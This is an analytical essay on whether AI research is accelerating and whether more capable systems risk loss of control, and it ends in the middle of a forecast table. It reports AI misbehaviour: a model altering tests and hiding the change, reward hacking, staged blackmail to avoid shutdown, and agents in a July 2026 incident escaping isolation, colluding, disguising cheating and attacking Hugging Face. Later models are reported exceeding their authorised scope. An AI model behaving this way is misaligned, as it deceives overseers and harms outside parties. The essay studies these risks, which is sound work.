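Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of software, which doubles when a new method needs half as much compute for the same result. Its growth rate is

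g = k × R^p / A^q,

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent q measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

When people do the research, steady progress usually takes more and more researchers. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.75, effort has to grow about 2.4-fold (2^(0.75/0.6)) with each doubling of A to keep the growth rate from falling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

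If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−q). Progress accelerates if p is larger than q and slows if p is smaller. The table gives an example of each, assuming that the first doubling takes eight months, the historical pace that Ho and colleagues estimated.

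| | p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | p = 0.6, q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | × 1.07 | × 0.90 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4.3 months | 20 months |
| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) | 5 years | 11 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 6.7 years. The accelerating example is less than two years faster, so passing the threshold does not by itself mean sudden change. The doublings in this example eventually become so short that A would reach infinity after about ten years. No real process can do that, so the exponents would have to change before then.

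The size of the initial jump may matter more than whether p exceeds q. If AI suddenly supplied ten times as much research effort, progress would immediately become about four times as fast (10^0.6), whatever the value of q. In the fading example, software would have to improve about 10,000-fold before progress slowed to its original pace. So even if the feedback fades, AI research may not stay slow.

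### Experiments and other bottlenecks

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Suppose that research effort combines labour L with experimental compute E,

R = L^s × E^(1−s),

where s is the weight of labour. If experimental compute stays fixed while AI labour grows with A, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(s×p−q). With equal weights (s = 0.5), the accelerating example becomes a fading one, because 2^(0.3−0.5) is 0.87. For these values of p and q, progress would accelerate only if labour had a weight above 83%.

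Nobody knows how much weight to give compute relative to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division. The median respondent would give up as much as 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months. This slightly supports the view that compute is the scarcer input, since the respondent would give up a larger share of staff than of compute.

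The limit is less strict than the formula implies. More efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, and a better researcher can learn more from each one. The supply of compute is also growing, since the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI earns companies more money, which they spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and consider it obvious that it already operates inside AI companies. But it depends on factories and power stations, so it works more slowly than a software-only loop.

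AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other process. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new network designs. They think "growth spurts" followed by slower periods are likely.

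### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

To test whether an acceleration would sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much software improves as research effort grows, how much AI's abilities add to that effort, and how much better software adds to those abilities. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

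The published data leave the return on research effort very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold for all stages of training together. The lowest estimate for pretraining the largest models is 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so effort weighted by cost has grown roughly 3-fold a year. The return is about 0.8 if software improved 2.5-fold a year (ln 2.5 / ln 3), and about 2.1 if it improved 10-fold. This rough calculation leaves out the compute that runs AI assistants, for which no data exist.

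By one estimate, AI's acceleration of its own development would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so over 16 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate, research would become four times as productive at 9% a point and nine times as productive at 15%.

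This suggests that AI had not yet reached the threshold when they published their estimate in September 2026. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so it could pass the threshold soon. The 9% figure also depends on the accuracy of the reports behind it, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to infer the pace of research from the models that a company releases. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and about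 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's main result is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval does not cover every source of error, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

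Much of the evidence for this comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold without counting the newest models. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could suggest that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

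METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration (its guess is about 80%) to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff METR interviewed said that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

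In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees claimed much larger gains. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

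METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, compute or new algorithms, and found no strong evidence of a bottleneck. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going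 faster.

The findings bear on Anthropic's safety rules, which set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic published a report on the risks of such AI in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

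### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

AI may be responsible for only part of a doubling in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reads METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. Multiplying the effects of the different causes instead of adding them gives nearly the same answer, because 1.9^0.8 is 1.67.

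The result depends on two uncertain numbers, so the table repeats the calculation with METR's wider range and with a share of 50%, the lowest that would still count as about half of the acceleration.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI, at a 50% share | Speed-up due to AI, at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

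Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, if half of normal progress comes from growing compute, which AI does not affect, and half from software, then software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. In the growth model with p = 0.6, this would take 4.3 times as much research effort. If experiments make up half of that effort and AI adds only labour, labour would have to increase 18-fold.

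That is more than even Anthropic's employees claim. Either the assumptions are too pessimistic, perhaps because AI also improves the choice of experiments, or AI contributed less than METR thinks. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's more detailed model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. After METR's report, the project's forecasters decided their model had been wrong, and they now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

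AI can make the problem more urgent by speeding up its own development, even if the speedup doesn't compound. If AI kept Anthropic at a constant 1.7 times its old pace, advances that would have taken five years would arrive in about three.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's own figures, published on 18 November in *The jagged frontier*, show a much smaller change. The company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

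Part of the difference from Anthropic may come from how the figures are compared. The two periods overlap, so any acceleration since August 2025 has raised both figures and narrowed the gap between them. A recent change also has little effect on a long average. If OpenAI had improved by 14 points a year at first and then doubled its pace for the last two and a half months, its average over about 15 months would still be only a little above 16. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, though, because METR's 1.9 is also an average over about a year.

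The starting points also differ. OpenAI compares itself with an industry trend that was already fast, while METR compares Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, when its growth may have been unusually slow. A company that had fallen behind could double its pace by returning to the normal rate, even if AI had contributed nothing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, and traced this to reasoning models. People developed those models largely without using AI to do the research, so how much of a speedup a company can credit to AI depends partly on the starting point it chooses.

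It is also possible that Anthropic really has gained more from AI. The companies have different models and may use them differently, and their versions of the index may not include the same tests. Without the removed data, outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

OpenAI's interviews suggest that AI still has a limited role in research, closer to assistance than automation, but that this is changing. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people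 with every important idea. However, one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than AI for long.

### How much weight the findings can bear

Sceptics can object that the index measures the kind of work AI improves at fastest. METR accepts that the tests favour tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam has used OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that success on such tests carries over poorly to ordinary research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate even if broad ones did not.

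This objection is strongest against the inference that AI will soon do every job. It is weaker against step 4, because an AI company can turn much of its research into measurable tasks, and progress on those alone could speed up development of the next model. METR's claim is also limited to well-specified tasks. Still, the objection means that the pace of progress on the index could double without the pace of progress towards AGI doubling too, particularly if AGI requires research judgment that the index does not measure.

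The missing evidence is a more serious problem. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean the hidden case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but readers cannot check this, and METR's uncertainty is a reason for caution.

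METR had some independence. It accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result. Anthropic had mixed interests. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and could gain from appearing to improve quickly, but the result was awkward because its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

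METR also examined only one company, Anthropic. OpenAI found only a modest increase, and Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration. These results don't refute METR's, because the companies differ and used different methods, but they make it unsafe to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace. Even so, one company with a lasting lead in automated research could be enough to make the risk urgent.

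Critics also point to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. Growth alone does not adequately explain the index's upward bend, because compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year and each multiplication adds about the same number of points, the index rises in a straight line. The line would bend upwards only if compute growth sped up, and METR is confident that growth in training compute did not.

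The remaining factor is the compute that runs AI agents. AI speeds up research partly through the use of more of this compute, so its growth isn't an alternative explanation for the acceleration, but it does affect how long the acceleration can last. At OpenAI, the work that agents do for each researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold in a year. Agent use can outpace the chip supply like this only while it takes up a small part of a company's compute. If the acceleration at Anthropic depends on a similar surge, development could stop accelerating once agents compete with training runs for the same chips, unless better software greatly reduces the compute each agent needs. Development would still be faster than before 2025.

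## Whether more capable systems would be dangerous

Faster development brings a catastrophe closer only if the systems it produces are dangerous, which is step 5 of the argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts possible harms by cause. People can misuse AI, AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended, and heavy reliance on AI can weaken institutions even if no single system goes wrong. The paper calls a risk catastrophic, as opposed to existential, if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery.

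Institutions usually weaken slowly, so the case for urgency depends mainly on misuse and unintended aims. Even without AGI, a system that is strong only in hacking or biology could do great harm if someone used it maliciously or ran it carelessly, so people who are sceptical of scaling can still worry about misuse. AI systems with unintended aims could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop them. This would require far more capable systems than today's, and most predictions of human extinction assume such a loss of control.

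### Hacking and biology

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

OpenAI's own ratings rose quickly after that. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity, as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model, a level meant for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to its full abilities.

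These ratings measure what a model can do in tests, often against simulated targets with no security team watching. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. That is true of large software companies, but if adoption is as slow as they argue, hospitals and water utilities will probably take much longer to install the fixes. Even so, victims can recover from most cyberattacks. An attack would meet Grey and Segerie's definition of a catastrophe only if it cut off power, water or food across many countries for a long time.

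A new pathogen could kill far more people, because it spreads by itself. AISI found in the same report that models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, and were up to 90% better at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

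The best evidence on what people can do with such help comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use LLMs and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

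The trial is good evidence that expert answers do not quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. But it is weak evidence that LLMs give no help, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of that number. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are closer to the "well-resourced" users in Anthropic's warning. No comparable trial has tested the models of 2026.

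LeCun thinks developers can deal with misuse by tuning LLMs not to give dangerous answers, as he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This works best while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train the refusals away. The protection therefore lasts only until a freely available model has the same ability.

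### The argument for loss of control

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto on why AI might take over. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. He says anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

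Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach an even more pessimistic conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main argument has four premises.

1. Training rewards high scores, which are not the same as what the developer wants.
2. Systems trained on long tasks learn to pursue goals over many steps.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and without anyone correcting the system or switching it off.
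4. Systems much more capable than people could gain those resources and resist correction, even if people fought back.

### Training for scores

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of building them. Training keeps whatever produces good results, and the system may end up with drives that differ from what the developer intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

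Soares gave a smaller example in an interview with Persuasion. Programmers had asked a model to fix their code, but it instead changed the tests that check the code. When they objected, it admitted the mistake and then did it again, this time hiding the change. Soares concluded that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something else.

Penalties for cheating may not solve the problem. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns one point 20% of the time. Cheating always earns the point unless a grader notices, in which case the model loses a point. If the grader notices a share d of the cheating, cheating earns an average of

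(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

On average, cheating scores higher than the 0.2 expected from honest work whenever the grader notices less than 40% of it. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so cheating scores higher unless the grader notices at least half of it. A model can therefore raise its score by cheating less or by cheating in ways that are harder to notice. Christiano says developers have seen both.

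Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on many other graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved as well as the normal model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it complied with requests it had previously refused.

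This is partly reassuring, since the cheating did not make the model malicious in general. But in a 2025 experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to recommend violence and praise Hitler. Together, the experiments support the premise that training can produce unintended aims, but they don't show that those aims will usually be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a system that misunderstands its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good answer to the old story of a machine that follows a careless order literally until it destroys the world. It is less convincing for a model that understands its instructions but cheats when checks are weak, because that model could do well in every trial with good checks. The objection also depends on companies waiting for proof of reliability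 before they give agents wide access, and the incident of July 2026 makes that doubtful.

### Goals, resources and power

Developers want agents that can work for days without help, so they reward persistence. The evidence that they have succeeded is mixed, since the research agents that Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested gave up quickly. A model that works hard to finish one task may also have no aim that outlasts it. But longer tasks need longer-lasting goals, and companies are deliberately training models for longer tasks.

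The premise about resources is called instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent can reach nine outcomes if it stays on and only one if someone switches it off. If its goal is one of these ten outcomes, chosen at random, there is a nine in ten chance that it must stay on to achieve it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for simple mathematical worlds.

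The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that power-seeking theorems do not establish that more capable systems would be dangerous. Avoiding one dead end in a small model world is very different from trying to disempower humanity. Training also doesn't pick goals at random, and a model that has learned from millions of examples of people following rules may well prefer outcomes in which it accepts correction.

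Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* explains how Christiano argues from cheating to a takeover without relying on the theorems. If a task is hard enough, a model can get the best score by seizing control of the grading. People would undo this if they found out, so the model has a reason to hide it, and might then compromise the whole company to protect it. In the extreme case, the only secure way to keep a perfect score is to make sure no one anywhere can interfere.

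Mowshowitz finds this plausible but lists several milder endings. The model might take its reward and stop there, or hold back because the risk is too great, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people reject Christiano's conclusion because they doubt that a small seizure of control would grow into a larger one. This is the weakest part of the argument, because researchers have seen models tamper with grading many times but have not seen one go on to seek lasting control over people.

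Loss of control might also happen gradually. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which AI makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. Companies and governments would do very well on indicators such as profits or reported crime, while the things those indicators stand for got worse and people lost the ability to change course. He treated this separately from the sudden breakdown that influence-seeking AI systems might cause.

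Christiano's premise that AI systems could win a conflict relies on continued progress. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks that if AI keeps progressing as it has since 2018, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. In his second lecture, he described the advantages they might have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

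In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that abilities will grow so fast, because improvements become harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can act only through the accounts, money and machines that people let it use, and organisations can limit its permissions, audit its actions and keep ways to shut it down. People would also have their own AI tools.

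Those limits protect people only if organisations enforce them, and competition gives organisations a reason to relax them. A company that checks every action its agents take will be slower than a rival that does not. A system that is very good at hacking can also gain permissions that nobody granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for systems that are somewhat better than people and weaker for the systems Christiano describes, but nobody has shown that such systems are close.

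### How likely the whole chain is

The argument fails if any necessary premise fails, so moderate doubts about each can make the conclusion unlikely. Carlsmith's report on this risk, which he discussed in a 2022 talk, divides the argument into six conditions. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones held. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Raising each of the first five by a tenth of its value and the last to 100% gives almost 9%, so small changes in the estimates can change the result a lot. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

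Christiano's estimates are higher and cover a much shorter period. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. By mid-November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

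He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. He also compares the chance of a takeover under the fastest possible development to a coin flip. If that figure applied to superintelligence built within the year, the risk would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%, which fits his statement that going at full speed would make the one-year risk significantly higher than 10%.

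Christiano stresses that he has no mathematical model and that any such number is a subjective opinion. His reasons for the increase since September are also mostly about speed. He was struck by AI's progress in mathematics in October and by METR's report on Anthropic, and he now puts the chance that AI research will keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from about 50%. Someone who doubts those findings, or that they carry over to other work, has less reason to accept his new estimate.

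### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun hopes to avoid the gap between scores and aims by designing a different kind of system. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a machine that plans with a world model and picks the action with the lowest "cost". Developers would write part of the cost themselves, and training could not change that part. A household robot, for example, might have a permanent rule that assigns an extremely high cost to any movement near a person's face while it holds a knife.

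This would have a real advantage over LLMs, whose aims nobody writes down. But developers would still have to write rules that cover situations they have not imagined, and a very capable planner might find harmful actions that satisfy the rules. The rules would also depend on the learned world model, so a rule about people's faces would do nothing if the model failed to recognise a face. No one has yet built such a system with abilities close to those of today's LLMs, so the proposal does not make existing models safe.

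LeCun is not worried about more capable systems either. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. Jets are a good reason to think engineers can make dangerous technology safe. But aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators could ground aircraft. AI developers can learn the same way only while their accidents remain small enough to recover from.

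### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, much of the evidence for loss of control came from staged tests. In the best-known one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and kept removing its other options. In July 2025, AISI criticised such tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and encouraging exaggerated conclusions.

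In July 2026 OpenAI had a serious, unstaged incident while testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that some of the problems were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising.

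OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within hours the agents found a general way to cheat. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to disqualify answers clearly obtained by cheating, so they worked together for days to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

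According to METR (2026), the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although early reports said they wanted to steal the answers. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In the worst cases the investigators found, an agent did something like submitting malicious code with a misleading description.

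LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident and calls it "totally preventable". In an October interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and blamed OpenAI for badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He thinks many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

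Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents hid their cheating from the scorer, cooperated, and seized control of the system evaluating them. Unlike agents attempting a takeover, he says, they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

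METR's findings support parts of both accounts. The agents sought a high score, as Christiano predicts in his first premise, and kept at it for days. The investigators named the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". But the agents' narrow goal limits the comparison with a takeover. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the findings suggests that they sought power for its own sake or for any purpose beyond the test.

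LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented this attack. His claim that the agents did what people asked is less convincing. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and before opening the message board, at least one agent had worked out that it could not solve its task legitimately. Mowshowitz's *AI #178* argues that OpenAI, too, focused too much on infrastructure, when the more serious problem was that its models would commit crimes to complete a trivial task. A stronger sandbox wouldn't remove that tendency, and a more capable model would be harder to contain.

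The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers, so the incident was not peculiar to one company. This fits both LeCun's complaint that the industry is bad at security and Christiano's claim that current training methods produce such behaviour.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to the agents' behaviour and reasoning during one week, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. Cotra's comparison is a personal judgment, and the findings about motive come mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not always reveal why they acted.

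### Whether scaling makes models safer

More capable models could be safer because they better understand what people want. Astra and its predecessors are much less likely than GPT-3 to misread a request. But the agents in the July incident did not misread their instructions, and their greater ability made them better at getting round the rules.

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compromising software that other organisations rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did this in 6.3% of runs.

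The increase does not prove that Astra was more likely than Sol to try to break the rules. The figures would be the same if both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. A successful attack would do the same harm either way, but the difference matters for judging whether alignment is getting worse or the same tendency is becoming more effective.

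GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a newer model that did not reliably obey. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI had solved the problem by then.

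LeCun could reasonably cite the decision as an example of safety standards working, since OpenAI found the fault and gave up a release. But withholding a model protects only the public. The main model in the July incident was also unreleased, and it did its damage from inside the company. If AI increasingly does the research that produces its successors, much of the use of the most capable systems will happen before anyone decides whether to release them.

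Growing use can also offset improvements in safety. Expected harm is roughly the number of tasks, times the rate of serious misbehaviour per task, times the harm per incident. Even if the rate at OpenAI had fallen tenfold between May and October, the 11-fold growth in agents' work would still have raised incidents per researcher by a tenth. More capable agents can also do more harm per incident.

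Christiano doubts that present methods can keep reducing the rate. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. It depends on people judging a model's work, and he expects large parts of AI development will soon be very hard for people to follow. He puts his own organisation's alternative's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

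People will then have to rely on AI to check AI, as the July investigation already did. The investigators had far too many records to read in the time available, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, though it had taken a small part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

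## What forecasts and surveys show

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is far higher than most forecasters would give. Published median dates for AGI run from 2027 to the end of the century. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts by five groups of experts and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

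### The main timelines

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its dates for 2026 come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the November update by Lifland and colleagues.

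The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people forecast, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It released its latest results in September 2026, as Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, but collected the answers in December 2024. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast.

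| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI, as the AI Futures Project defines it | | 2028 |
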